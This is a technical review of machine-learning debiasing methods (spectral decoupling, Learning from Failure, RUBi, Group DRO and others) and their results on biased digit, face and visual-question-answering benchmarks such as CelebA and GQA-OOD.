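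Spectral decoupling uses only one network. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to address a problem that arises when one feature is much easier to learn than others. Once the network can classify an example from that feature, the example's loss and gradient are small, so the network learns little else from it.

With two labels, the gradient from an example has size 0.5 when the network gives each label a probability of 50%. If colour alone raises the score for the right label to 5, the network gives that label a probability of 99.3%, and the gradient shrinks to 0.007. The digit's shape may also predict the label, but almost no gradient remains for the network to learn from it.

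The remedy adds a penalty on large scores to the cross-entropy:

CE + (λ/2) × ‖ŷ‖²

where ŷ stands for the network's raw scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1 in the example above, the loss is lowest at a score of about 1.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84. Pushing the score to 5 by colour alone now raises the loss, so training limits the network's response to colour and leaves room for its response to shape.

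Pezeshki and colleagues formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified model of very wide networks with two labels and two coupled features of unequal strength. They replace weight decay, the usual penalty on the size of the network's weights, with the penalty on the network's scores. In their model, this removes the coupling, so how well the network fits one example no longer depends on the others.

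Spectral decoupling, a penalty added in training, weakens a network's reliance on the shortcut but doesn't remove it. Pezeshki and colleagues trained networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with colour as the bias, and reversed the link with colour in the test. A quarter of the labels were wrong on purpose, so the best possible score was 75%. Standard training scored 23.7% and spectral decoupling 68.4%. When the researchers erased the digits and left only the colours, both networks scored 9.4%, which shows that both had learned to follow colour. The network with spectral decoupling was less confident in its predictions from colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present. The researchers tuned all the methods on the test distribution and caution that the result only shows what control the penalty can give.

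For CelebA they used a variant that penalises the distance from a chosen score γ instead of from zero:

CE + (λ/2) × ‖ŷ − γ‖²

They tuned λ and γ separately for each hair colour. With a larger network, ResNet-50, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. Their table lists 81.2% as the worst-group accuracy of Learning from Failure, but the original paper reports that figure as the accuracy on all bias-conflicting images.

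### Five methods that use bias labels

When one bias is labelled in the seven-bias digits, group upweighting gives an image with an untypical value of that bias 21 times the weight of an image with the typical value. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) instead adjusts the weights during training to reduce the loss of the group with the highest loss.

IRMv1, a form of invariant risk minimisation, treats each group as a separate environment. It adds a penalty if scaling the network's scores slightly up or down would lower the loss in any one environment. The penalty is meant to favour features that work equally well in all environments.

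Adversarial debiasing trains a second branch to predict the bias from the main network's features, and trains the main network to make that prediction fail. This comparison uses a version called Learning Not to Learn.

RUBi is the only bias ensemble, and here its bias-only branch receives the bias labels. Shrestha and colleagues chose it because it did better than other ensembles in preliminary tests.

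### Faces: gains from labels, and a tilt towards "blond"

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over groups for the faces and measured on the unbiased test for the digits. For the digits, each explicit method had labels for one bias at a time, and the table reports its average accuracy over the seven choices.

| Method | Bias labels in training | CelebA | Seven-bias digits |
|---|---|---|---|
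| Standard training | No | 80.3 | 42.0 |
| Group upweighting | Yes | 87.4 | 30.1 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5 | 27.2 |
| RUBi | Yes | 87.2 | 38.9 |
| Adversarial debiasing | Yes | 79.2 | 40.6 |
| IRMv1 | Yes | 79.8 | 38.7 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 77.8 | 56.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6 | 41.3 |

On the faces, three of the five explicit methods gained about seven or eight points, and spectral decoupling did as well without using bias labels in training. Judging by the accuracy on each group, these gains seem to come from two different sources.

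| Method | Men, not blond | Men, blond | Women, not blond | Women, blond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.3 | 42.8 | 95.9 | 83.3 |
| Group upweighting | 89.3 | 77.8 | 87.4 | 95.0 |
| Group DRO | 91.2 | 80.0 | 90.9 | 92.1 |
| RUBi | 96.6 | 68.9 | 94.3 | 89.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 96.0 | 46.1 | 90.4 | 80.0 |
| Spectral decoupling | 96.4 | 73.3 | 88.0 | 96.6 |

All four successful methods became more accurate on blond people of both sexes and less accurate on everyone else. Shrestha and colleagues interpret this as the methods shifting predictions towards one hair colour instead of learning to recognise hair colour better. A network that predicted "blond" more often would show the same pattern. It would also have a higher mean accuracy over the groups, because blond people make up only about 15% of the photographs but two of the four groups.

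Some of the improvement probably comes from relying less on gender. The difference in accuracy between blond women and blond men fell from 40.5 points with standard training to 23.3 with spectral decoupling, 20.2 with RUBi and 12.1 with Group DRO. A general tendency to predict blond hair more often would also narrow this difference somewhat, because accuracy on blond women has less room to rise, so the figures don't cleanly separate the two effects. RUBi lost the least accuracy on non-blond people, at most 2.7 points for either men or women.

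### Digits: what happens to the biases without labels

RUBi averaged 38.9% on the digits, but its accuracy varied widely depending on which bias it was given labels for. With labels for the distractors' colour, the background colour, the texture's colour or the texture, it scored between 43.1% and 49.5%, better than standard training. It scored 34.5% with labels for the distractors' shape, 26.6% with labels for the digit's position and 24.0% with labels for the digit's colour. Adversarial debiasing also did slightly better than standard training for two of the seven biases. The paper's text describes all the explicit methods as worse than standard training on this dataset, which is true only of their averages.

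To see which biases a network used, Shrestha and colleagues compared its accuracy on images where a feature had its typical value with its accuracy on the remaining images. A large gap means the network relies on the feature. With standard training, the gap was 31.2 points for background colour, 30.0 for the distractors' shape and 29.5 for their colour.

When RUBi had labels for background colour, the gap for background colour fell to 4.2 points, but the gaps for the distractors' shape and colour rose to 32.6 and 32.9. One would expect this if a network can combine the remaining features into an equally good shortcut.

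Sometimes the remaining biases hurt accuracy more than before. When given labels for the digit's colour, RUBi reduced the gap for that colour from 35.9 to 4.3 points, but the gap for the distractors' shape rose to 37.1. On images with an untypical distractor shape, accuracy fell from 39.2% to 20.2%. Group upweighting was even less accurate on these images, at 15.7%.

The results for position are harder to explain. The standard network hardly used the digit's position, with a gap of only 6.7 points, probably because convolutional networks are poor at telling where in an image something is. There was little reliance on position to remove, yet labelling it still lowered RUBi's accuracy by 15 points and group upweighting's by 21. Labelling background colour raised RUBi's accuracy, even though colour and position predict the digit equally well in training and so should cause a similar loss of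 training signal. Tuning may be part of the reason, since the researchers chose the settings for all seven cases in a single run with labels for the distractors' shape.

Whether a network picks up a regularity also depends on its design. When Shrestha and colleagues added layers that give the network the coordinates of each location, the gaps for position grew from 2.2–8.7 points across the methods to 11.1–25.6 points.

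Learning from Failure scored 56.6% because its biased network can learn whatever mixture of the seven biases is easiest. The main network then concentrates on the images where that mixture fails. The gaps narrowed for every bias except position, but most remained large, and the gap for the digit's colour was still 28.4 points.

Spectral decoupling made no real difference, at 41.3%. Recent theory offers a possible reason. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks trained on clustered data in which most examples share the shortcut. They show that such networks learn features of the larger clusters faster and also respond to them more strongly after training, provided that examples vary within each cluster. Their formula for squared-error training gives the size of the response as

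π‖μ‖ / (σ² + π‖μ‖²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, μ is its centre and σ² is the average variance within clusters. The formula assumes that the centres are at right angles to each other. If each centre is at distance 1 and the variance is 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a response of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With a variance of 0.001, both are close to 1. Lim and colleagues also show that shortcuts can still dominate the decision boundary under spectral decoupling, so limiting the size of the scores doesn't necessarily give the other features equal influence.

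### Labelling more of the biases

If unlabelled biases cause the trouble, labelling more of them should help. Shrestha and colleagues added labels one feature at a time, in this order: distractor shape, texture, digit colour, background colour, texture colour, distractor colour and position. On the unbiased test, standard training scores 42.0% and guessing scores 10%.

| Number of labelled biases | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
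|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group upweighting | 21.5 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 30.1 | 38.8 | 43.2 | 44.0 |
| Group DRO | 25.2 | 17.4 | 18.4 | 19.9 | 21.9 | 19.7 | 16.6 |
| RUBi | 34.5 | 27.9 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 44.1 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| IRMv1 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 24.9 | 25.6 | 28.4 | 24.8 | 21.8 |

RUBi's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, but the network wasn't always guessing. With labels for five biases, it based its answers almost entirely on the distractors' colour, the only unlabelled bias it could easily use. It was right on 88.2% of images with the typical distractor colour and on 1.2% of the others. Once that colour was labelled too, accuracy was about 10% whether or not the colour was typical.

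Removing the shortcuts therefore didn't make the main network learn the digit's shape. A bias-only branch with labels for all seven features could classify about 98% of the training images correctly by itself. This leaves the main network little error to learn from, which is an extreme case of bias over-estimation.

Group upweighting recovered instead, probably because its weights became more equal. Seven labelled features and ten digits make 100 million possible groups, far more than the number of images. Most images are therefore alone or nearly alone in their group and get similar weights, which makes training closer to standard training. But images in which six or seven features have their typical values share larger groups and get much less weight. This may be why the method ended slightly above standard training.

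Shrestha and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that researchers should focus on implicit methods because explicit ones need extra labels and do worse in realistic settings. Only one of the two implicit methods beat standard training on the digits, and it did worse than standard training on the faces. RUBi is also only one example of a bias ensemble, and its results on digits with one colour bias vary widely between studies.

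### Learning from Failure depends on its settings

For hair colour on CelebA, Nam and colleagues report that Learning from Failure raised mean accuracy over groups from 70.3% to 84.2%. Shrestha and colleagues used the same architecture, ResNet-18, but found that accuracy fell from 80.3% to 77.8%, and they could not replicate the original result. The two studies' results for standard training differ by ten points, so part of the reported gain may reflect a weaker baseline. Their results for Learning from Failure also differ, by 6.4 points.

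The value of q explains some of this. At the default of 0.7, Shrestha and colleagues' network recognised 86% of the blond men but did badly on the other groups. They got the best mean at q = 0.1, where the biased network's loss is close to ordinary cross-entropy. In the earlier test on coloured digits, the method did nothing useful with ordinary cross-entropy, so it isn't surprising that accuracy on blond men rose only from 42.8% to 46.1%. The best value for the seven-bias digits was 0.5. Nam and colleagues used 0.7 throughout and did not describe how to choose q.

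A researcher who doesn't know the bias would have to choose q without a validation set balanced across the groups. To test how much this matters, Shrestha and colleagues selected networks by a weighted validation accuracy:

Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α × Acc_g / Σ p_g^α

where Acc_g is the accuracy on group g and p_g is that group's share of the data. At α = 1 the groups count in proportion to their size, at 0 they count equally, and at −1 the rarest groups count most. As α varied from −1 to 2, the chosen networks' accuracy on blond men varied most for group upweighting, Group DRO and RUBi. For Learning from Failure, accuracy varied widely on blond men and also on the other groups.

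### When the biased network learns the task

The biased network sees every training image, so it can gradually learn the real task. In the earlier example, it gave the right label for a conflicting image a probability of 0.05. If that probability later rises to 0.90, the image's weight falls from 0.85 to 0.17, and the main network loses much of the signal it needs.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) tested this by removing conflicting images from the biased network's training data, while the main network still trained on everything. In BFFHQ, one of their datasets, the task is to classify faces by age, the bias is gender, and 1% of the training images were conflicting. With ordinary cross-entropy for the biased network, removing 80% of the conflicting images raised the main network's accuracy on an unbiased test from 62.1% to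 79.4%. Removing 80% of the aligned images too lowered accuracy to 69.1%, so the biased network also needs enough aligned images to learn the bias.

Nobody knows which images are conflicting when the bias has no labels, so Lee and colleagues estimate it. They train five networks for 1,000 steps each, a fiftieth of the full training. An image stays in the biased network's data only if at least three of the five give its label a probability of 0.99 or more. They call the procedure BiasEnsemble. It averages over several networks because one network may detect gender mainly from lips and another mainly from hair. The table gives accuracy on the unbiased BFFHQ test, in percent:

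| Conflicting images in training | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 55.6 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 82.9 |
| Learning from Failure | 65.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 79.8 |
| Learning from Failure with BiasEnsemble | 67.4 | 75.1 | 80.3 | 85.5 |

Learning from Failure gained almost ten points when conflicting images were rarest, but fell three points below standard training when they made up 5% of the data. With more conflicting images, the standard network needs less debiasing, and the biased network has more chance to learn the task. The self-ensemble showed the same weakness on digits without colour. BiasEnsemble restored the gain at 5%. Lee and colleagues report each run's best test accuracy, so the figures for all the methods are somewhat inflated.

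Using several biased networks in the main stage without removing any images worked less well, because each network gradually learned the task. *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) also uses several biased networks. It trains them with generalised cross-entropy and makes them diverse so that together they capture the bias more reliably.

### Newer methods with and without bias labels

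A bias ensemble can also be implicit. In *DeNetDM*, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024) train a deep and a shallow network together as a product of experts, without specifying the bias. They add the two networks' features and pass the sum to a shared linear classifier, which in effect multiplies the networks' probabilities. The deep network comes to specialise in the bias and the shallow one in the task. They explain this by arguing that features that need many dimensions to represent, such as the shape of a digit, are less likely to be preserved through many layers than simple ones such as colour.

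This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the bias-only model is the weaker of the two. Because the shallow network may be too simple for the task, a second stage trains a new main network of the desired size alongside the frozen deep network. The new network is also trained to match the shallow network's predictions.

On coloured digits with 0.5% conflicting images, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues report that their method reached 74.7% accuracy on an unbiased test, against 35.2% for standard training, 52.5% for Learning from Failure and 63.1% for Group DRO, which had bias labels. On the conflicting images of BFFHQ, their method scored 75.7% and Learning from Failure 62.2%. Group DRO was slightly better on small distorted photographs when 5% of the images were conflicting, at 57.3% against 56.3%. The method needs no bias labels during training, but the researchers tuned the deep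 and shallow networks on a small validation set with bias labels.

Newer methods that use bias labels handle multiple biases better than those in the 2022 comparison did. In *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi train one extra network for each labelled bias and add its features to those of the main network, giving more weight to the biases whose features most resemble the main ones. They then discard the extra networks and fine-tune the main one with a penalty for using the bias directions.

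They tested it on digits with biased digit and background colours. When each colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images, their method scored 74.6% on an unbiased test, compared with 25.5% for standard training. BAdd, which is in effect a product of experts, scored 69.5%. Combining models can therefore also work with two strong biases if both have labels, but this comparison did not test seven.

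Not every method that uses bias labels improved on standard training. When Dwivedi and colleagues used CelebA to predict gender, with lipstick as the bias, standard training scored 93.2% on the unbiased measure and their method scored 96.7%, but an earlier method, FairKL, scored 82.7%. Their method also requires a label for every bias on every training image. No such labels exist for a bias that nobody has noticed, and Dwivedi and colleagues suggest, as the next step, discovering biases automatically from a network's systematic errors.

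## Visual questions with rare answers (GQA-OOD): bias ensembles lose accuracy

On VQA-CP v2, RUBi was about seven points more accurate than standard training, and Learned-Mixin about nine. On GQA-OOD, which scores common (head) and rare (tail) answers separately, they were about eight and twelve points less accurate. The GQA-OOD test set doesn't reverse the answer frequencies of the training set.

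### Rare answers without a reversal

The questions come from GQA, a dataset about real photographs. A program generated them from annotations of the objects in each picture and the relations between them. The annotations also sort the questions into narrow "local groups", such as questions about the colour of roses. Balancing the training set to make the answers more evenly distributed left about a tenth of the raw data. *Enhanced Reasoning via Multimodal LLMs and Collaborative Inference* (Wen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) puts the balanced set at about 943,000 questions.

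Kervadec and colleagues leave this training set as it is and only select questions for validation and testing. They first look for lopsided groups, using normalised entropy:

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log d

where pᵢ is the share of the group's questions that have answer i, and d is the number of different answers. The value is 1 if all answers are equally common and approaches 0 if one of them dominates. They keep the groups that score below 0.9. A group in which four answers have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% scores 0.68 and stays. One with shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% scores 0.96 and drops out.

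They then divide the answers in each remaining group into head and tail, with the cut-off at 1.2 times the group's average number of questions per answer. If the first group has 100 questions and four answers, the average is 25 and the cut-off is 30, so the answer with 70 questions belongs to the head and the other three to the tail. The test set has 1,733 head questions and 1,063 tail questions, and covers only 388 images. The validation set is much larger, with 51,045 questions.

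Unlike in VQA-CP v2, the usual answers are the same in training and test. Most roses are red in both, for example. The tail contains the exceptions, so following the usual frequencies fails there, and avoiding the usual answer could still raise the tail score, especially in groups with only two answers. But the same network also has to answer the head questions, where avoiding the usual answer would sharply lower accuracy, so researchers can detect this side effect from the head score without a second network. GQA-OOD also has a validation set with its own head and tail, so researchers don't need to tune their methods on the test set.

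The main drawback is that the questions are artificial. Their wording follows templates, and GQA's answers cover only 70% of those in VQA v2.

### Both scores fall

Kervadec and colleagues tested three bias ensembles, all with UpDn as the main network. RUBi had its usual question-only branch. The other two used a fixed table of answer frequencies as the bias-only model, with a separate row for every local group. One combined the table with the main network in a plain product of experts, and the other was Learned-Mixin, which adjusts the table's influence with a gate. They left out Learned-Mixin's entropy penalty because it lowered accuracy further. The figures are percentages on the test set:

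| Network | Tail | Head | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, no image | 17.8 | 24.1 | 21.6 |
| Question-only network | 24.0 | 34.8 | 30.7 |
| Standard training | 42.1 | 49.1 | 46.4 |
| RUBi | 35.7 | 40.8 | 38.8 |
| RUBi, branch kept at test time | 42.1 | 49.4 | 46.7 |
| Learned-Mixin | 32.2 | 35.9 | 34.5 |
| Product of experts, fixed frequencies | 30.8 | 34.5 | 33.1 |

The results for UpDn and the ensembles are averages over at least four runs. The standard deviation was about one point for standard training and up to 2.7 points for RUBi, so chance doesn't explain losses of this size.

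All three ensembles lost accuracy on the head questions and also lost between 6 and 11 points on the rare answers. Giving up a valid cue could explain a drop on the head questions alone, but not on both. With the fixed frequencies, the debiased network answered head questions no better than a network that never saw the image (34.5% against 34.8%).

The ensembles did reduce the networks' dependence on common answers. The difference between head and tail accuracy was 7.0 points with standard training, 5.1 with RUBi and 3.7 with each of the other two. Kervadec and colleagues also lowered the cut-off for the tail so that it contained progressively rarer answers. On the rarest, the debiased networks did about as well as the standard one. They conclude that the methods partly kept the bias out of the main network, but that this didn't help it learn what it needed for rare answers.

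The same paper lists very different results for these methods on VQA-CP v2. Learned-Mixin scores highest on that test, at 52.0% compared with 40.1% for standard training, but it scores ten points below standard training on GQA-OOD's tail. A method can therefore do well when answer frequencies are reversed and still be poor at recognising rare answers.

### Where the lost knowledge went

RUBi normally discards its question-only branch and mask at test time. When Kervadec and colleagues kept them, accuracy returned to 42.1% on the tail and 49.4% on the head, matching standard training to within the spread between runs. The full RUBi model had therefore learned the task about as well as an ordinary network, and whatever the main network lacked must have been in the branch or in how the two worked together.

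In language inference, multiplying the bias-only model back in restored accuracy on MNLI but brought back the errors on HANS, as one would expect if the bias-only model held a shortcut. But on GQA-OOD, restoring the bias-only branch helped with rare answers too. A preference for common answers alone couldn't do that, so the branch must also have held knowledge that the task requires.

One candidate is the kind of answer a question calls for. "What colour is the rose?" needs a colour, whether the rose is a common red or a rare blue. A network can learn this from the question alone, so a question-only branch will learn it along with the answer frequencies, and the training loss doesn't require the main network to learn it too.

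The problem is clearest in a product of experts. Training lowers the main network's score for a wrong answer in proportion to the answer's combined probability, which is proportional to p_m × p_b, the main network's probability times the bias-only model's. If "left" never occurs as an answer in the group about roses, the frequency table gives it a p_b of zero. Its combined probability is then also zero, however high the main network scores it, so training never corrects that score. The formula for the ideal main network, P(Y|X) / p_b, doesn't determine the score either, because its value for "left" is zero divided by zero. The main network can therefore give almost any answer once the table is removed.

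RUBi's mask can have the same effect. Suppose the main network's raw scores are 6 for "red", 4 for "blue" and 7 for "left", so it answers "left" without the mask. If the mask values are 1, 1 and 0.1, the masked scores are 6, 4 and 0.7, which give "red" a probability of about 88%.

Some of the mistakes that Kervadec and colleagues show fit this explanation. Asked "Is the shirt brown or blue?", the RUBi network answered "light blue", which was not one of the options. Asked "Which kind of clothing is white?", both networks trained with frequency tables answered "long sleeved". The standard network also got both questions wrong, but its answers, "blue" and "coat", were of the right kind. On a third question, about what a man was on, the debiased networks gave a wrong but sensible answer, "bicycle". We can't tell from a few chosen examples how common such mistakes are. GQA's validity score measures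 how often an answer is of the kind the question asks for, but the paper doesn't report it.

The size of the groups probably matters as well. According to the same paper, the product of experts with fixed frequencies scored 63.2% on VQA v2, against 63.5% for standard training, but only 39.6% on the ordinary GQA test, against 51.6%. The table for VQA v2 has a row for each question type, based on thousands of questions with many different answers, so it gives few answers a probability of zero. The table for GQA has a row for each local group. Shrestha and colleagues count 133,328 of these groups, with an average of about seven training questions each, so a row can contain only a handful of the 1,833 possible answers and gives all the others a probability of zero.

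### One ensemble, three descriptions of the bias

Han and colleagues reran RUBi on GQA-OOD and changed only what its bias-only branch received. It was either the question, the label of the local group, or the label of the global group. Global groups are much broader: there are 115 of them, and each covers one type of answer, such as colours. They also tested the greedy ensemble, which gives less weight to examples that the bias-only model gets right, and two implicit methods. The main network was again UpDn. The table shows a selection of their results, in percent:

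| Method | Input to the bias-only model | All | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 46.9 | 49.4 | 42.7 |
| RUBi | Question | 45.5 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| RUBi | Local group | 20.5 | 22.3 | 17.5 |
| RUBi | Global group | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Greedy ensemble, λ = 1 | Question | 47.4 | 50.1 | 43.1 |
| Greedy ensemble, λ = 1 | Local group | 47.8 | 50.4 | 43.7 |
| Greedy ensemble, λ = 1 | Global group | 49.0 | 52.1 | 44.0 |
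| Greedy ensemble, rising λ | Global group and question | 49.2 | 52.0 | 44.7 |
| Greedy self-ensemble, λ = 1 | Same as the main network | 47.0 | 49.2 | 42.6 |
| Learning from Failure | Not told the bias | 47.1 | 49.5 | 43.0 |
| Spectral decoupling | None | 47.6 | 50.1 | 44.5 |

(RUBi's overall score with global groups can't really be higher than both its head and tail scores, so one of the three figures must be slightly off.)

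RUBi's accuracy varied by 38 points depending on how the researchers described the bias. A researcher who wants to remove "language bias" could reasonably choose any of the three descriptions, and the method doesn't indicate which is safe.

The greedy ensemble was much less sensitive. All twelve versions that Han and colleagues tried scored between 47.0% and 49.2%, and all matched or beat standard training. Methods with an explicit bias-only model therefore don't always lose accuracy on GQA-OOD. Han and colleagues explain that the bias-only models are rarely confident on this dataset, so the main network's training labels hardly change.

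The way the methods use the bias-only model may matter just as much. In RUBi and a product of experts, the main network only has to be right in combination with the bias-only model. In the greedy ensemble, the bias-only model affects how much each example counts, but the main network has to produce the answer alone, so it has to learn that a question about colour needs a colour. The local-group results support this. Subtracting local-group frequencies in a product of experts lowered the accuracy of Kervadec and colleagues' network by 13 points, while the greedy ensemble gained about one point with a bias-only model based on the same groups. However, the two results come from different implementations, so the comparison isn't controlled.

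### More groups, and usually less accuracy

Shrestha and colleagues had earlier tested five explicit methods with several definitions of the bias. The coarsest was a label that says only whether the answer belongs to the head or the tail. The others were the global group, the answer itself and the local group. RUBi's branch received only this label. The table gives the mean of head and tail accuracy, in percent, by number of groups:

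| Method | 2 (head or tail) | 115 (global group) | 1,833 (answer) | 133,328 (local group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group upweighting | 43.3 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 24.2 |
| Group DRO | 46.9 | 10.8 | 28.6 | 19.4 |
| RUBi | 44.1 | 5.6 | – | 22.6 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 42.9 | 32.4 | – | 10.7 |
| IRMv1 | 47.2 | 40.4 | 35.8 | 33.8 |

Standard training scored 44.8%, Learning from Failure 45.1% and spectral decoupling 46.9%. With two groups, the explicit methods scored from 1.9 points below standard training to 2.4 points above it. With more groups, all of them did worse than standard training, most by a wide margin.

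The paper attributes this to the number of groups. That fits three of the methods, whose accuracy falls steadily as the number of groups grows, but not RUBi or Group DRO, which both did worst with 115 groups and recovered somewhat with 133,328. How much the label reveals about the answer also seems to matter, at least for RUBi. A head-or-tail label carries almost no information about which of 1,833 answers is right, so RUBi's branch can predict little from it, and RUBi lost less than a point.

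Group upweighting gives a question that is alone in its group as much weight as a whole group of a thousand, so a few odd questions can dominate training. Group DRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss, and among many groups there may always be one that the network can't learn. These are plausible reasons for the failures, but the experiments don't isolate them.

The figures also come from single runs, and the researchers chose the methods' settings by training on only a tenth of the data, about 94,000 questions. This smaller set had fewer questions than there are local groups, with many groups missing and only one or two questions in most of the others. Settings that suited it may not have suited the full set, which is a good reason to distrust the exact scores with local groups. This problem matters less for RUBi's collapse with global groups, which Han and colleagues also found.

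### Weak bias, revealing labels or failed training

Han and colleagues suggest that the training data has less bias to remove than VQA-CP v2, because a program wrote the questions and GQA's creators balanced the answers. Some evidence supports this. Balancing had already raised a standard network's accuracy on the rarest answers by about a quarter of its final value, so it may have left less bias for the other methods to remove.

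A weak bias can explain why debiasing didn't improve accuracy, but not why accuracy fell. On digits without colour, RUBi lowered accuracy only when its bias-only model could learn to classify the digits.

A model that sees only the question can also learn part of the GQA task. Kervadec and colleagues report that such a model reaches 39.1% on the ordinary GQA test, compared with 43.0% on VQA v2. The full network reaches 51.6% on GQA, so the question alone gives about three-quarters of that accuracy. Questions remain very informative after balancing, even if they favour one answer less strongly. An ensemble that treats all of this information as bias will subtract much of what the network needs to learn the task.

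Another possibility is that the group labels nearly determine the answer. In a local group with one training question, the frequency table gives the right answer a probability of 1, so the main network learns nothing from that question. Groups average about seven questions, so many questions could lose most of their effect on training this way. Given enough training, a learned branch could also memorise the small groups.

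This probably contributes to the losses with local groups but can't fully explain them. A global group covers thousands of training questions with different answers, so its label doesn't reveal the answer, yet RUBi did far worse with global groups than with local ones. The greedy ensemble also reduces the weight of questions that the bias-only model answers confidently, and it lost no accuracy with local groups.

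The remaining possibility is that training broke down. RUBi with global groups received both the image and the question but scored 7.2%, while a 115-row table that gives the most common answer for each global group scores 21.6%. Two papers found a collapse of this size, and the standard deviation in the later one was about half a point, so it wasn't an unlucky run. That consistency doesn't rule out a breakdown, because training can fail the same way every time.

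If the main network left the choice of answer type to the branch, its accuracy could fall this low without any failure in training. The table with 115 rows always gives an answer of the right type, but the network might not once its branch is removed. This would also explain why global groups did more harm than local ones, since a branch can easily learn which answers belong to each of 115 types but has few examples from which to learn each of the 133,328 local groups. This explanation doesn't account for why a branch that reads the whole question did so much less damage, since that branch can also recognise a question about colour.

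Keeping the branch at test time would help to distinguish these explanations. A return to about 46% accuracy, as in Kervadec and colleagues' network, would mean that training had worked and the knowledge was in the branch, while accuracy still near 7% would mean that training had failed. Neither paper reports this test for the group labels. For the ordinary question-only branch, the test has been done and rules out failed training.

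### Why RUBi lost six points in one study and one in another

With its usual question-only branch, RUBi lost 6.4 points on the tail and 7.6 overall in the experiments of Kervadec and colleagues, but 1.1 on the tail and 1.4 overall in the reruns by Han and colleagues. Both papers used the same main network and test set, and their results for standard training agree to within about half a point, so the difference is specific to RUBi.

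Chance accounts for only part of the six-point gap between the two studies' averages for RUBi's tail accuracy, which had a standard deviation of 2.3 points in the first study and 0.5 in the second. The training settings also differed. Kervadec and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate that rose and then fell. For their experiments on visual questions, Han and colleagues describe using Adamax, a variant of Adam, with a learning rate that started at 0.001. Both trained for 20 passes through the data in batches of 512.

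RUBi may be unusually sensitive to such choices because its loss doesn't specify how much each of its two parts should contribute to the answer. Small differences in training could determine whether the main network can answer alone. A model trained in the standard way has no second part, which would explain why the baselines agree so well. Neither paper tested this explanation by varying the optimiser.

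In both studies, RUBi lowered accuracy on common (head) and rare (tail) answers, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

### Gains of a few questions

The implicit methods avoided these losses but gained little. In the reruns by Han and colleagues, Learning from Failure raised overall accuracy by 0.1 points, less than the standard deviation between runs. It raised tail accuracy by 0.3 points, or about three of the 1,063 questions.

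Spectral decoupling did better, gaining 0.7 points overall and 1.8 points on the tail (about 19 questions). Its tail accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so even this gain is uncertain. Shrestha and colleagues, who ran each method once, found that it raised the mean of head and tail accuracy by 2.1 points, while Learning from Failure raised it by 0.3. Both studies found an improvement with spectral decoupling, which is some evidence that it helps.

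The small test set also adds uncertainty. If a network's true accuracy on rare answers is 42%, its score on 1,063 randomly chosen questions would typically be off by about 1.5 points. Comparisons between two networks have less error when both answer the same questions, because they face the same easy and hard ones, but repeating the training doesn't remove the error.

The best version of the greedy ensemble gained 2.3 points overall and 1.9 on the tail, more than either implicit method. It was the best of twelve versions, so some of its lead may be luck. Still, it is an explicit method that needed information about the bias, so Shrestha and colleagues' advice to prefer implicit methods doesn't follow from these results. On GQA-OOD, whether a method subtracted a bias or only reweighted examples made a larger difference than whether the researcher specified the bias.

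### Shortcuts that use the image as well

A question-only branch can't capture a shortcut that combines the question with the image. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched VQA v2 for such shortcuts and used them to build another test, VQA-CE (for "counterexamples").

They reduced each training example to the words in the question, the objects a detector found in the image, and the answer. An algorithm then searched for combinations that occurred in at least about eight examples and turned them into rules. One rule is that if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, the answer is "tennis". This rule was right for 98.05% of the 667 training examples it applied to and 98.97% of 291 validation examples. They discarded rules that were right less than 30% of the time, and when several rules had the same conditions but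 different answers, they kept only the most accurate one.

This left about 1.12 million rules, of which about 90% combined words and objects. About 50,000 used only words, the kind of shortcut that a question-only model can learn. For most examples, the most reliable applicable rule used both. VQA-CE measures accuracy on validation questions for which the rules give wrong answers. For instance, one image contains a racket, but the correct answer to "What sport field is in the background?" is "soccer". Both UpDn and ViLBERT, a pretrained network, answered "tennis".

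The test works with any network trained on VQA v2, so researchers don't have to train a second one on altered data. Like the hard subsets in language inference, it could in principle give a higher score to a network that has learned to avoid the shortcut's answer.

Even so, Dancette and colleagues found that most debiasing methods didn't significantly improve accuracy on the counterexamples, and often lowered average accuracy over the full validation set. The results on GQA-OOD are similar, despite different training data, questions and definitions of a difficult example, which suggests that the losses there aren't just an effect of its artificial questions or balanced training set. The methods may fail to improve accuracy on VQA-CE for a different reason, however, because the bias-only models weren't designed to capture most of its shortcuts.

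*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) introduced the VQA-VS benchmark to address the same concern, that networks can learn shortcuts other than regularities between questions and answers.

### Better vision and multimodal language models

Changing the network has raised accuracy on rare answers more than debiasing has. Kervadec and colleagues also tested several stronger networks, all with standard training. LXMERT, pretrained on about nine million image-text pairs, scored 49.8% on the tail and 57.7% on the head, which is 7.7 and 8.6 points higher than UpDn. BAN, which relates words to image regions differently, beat UpDn by 5.1 and 2.8 points without such pretraining.

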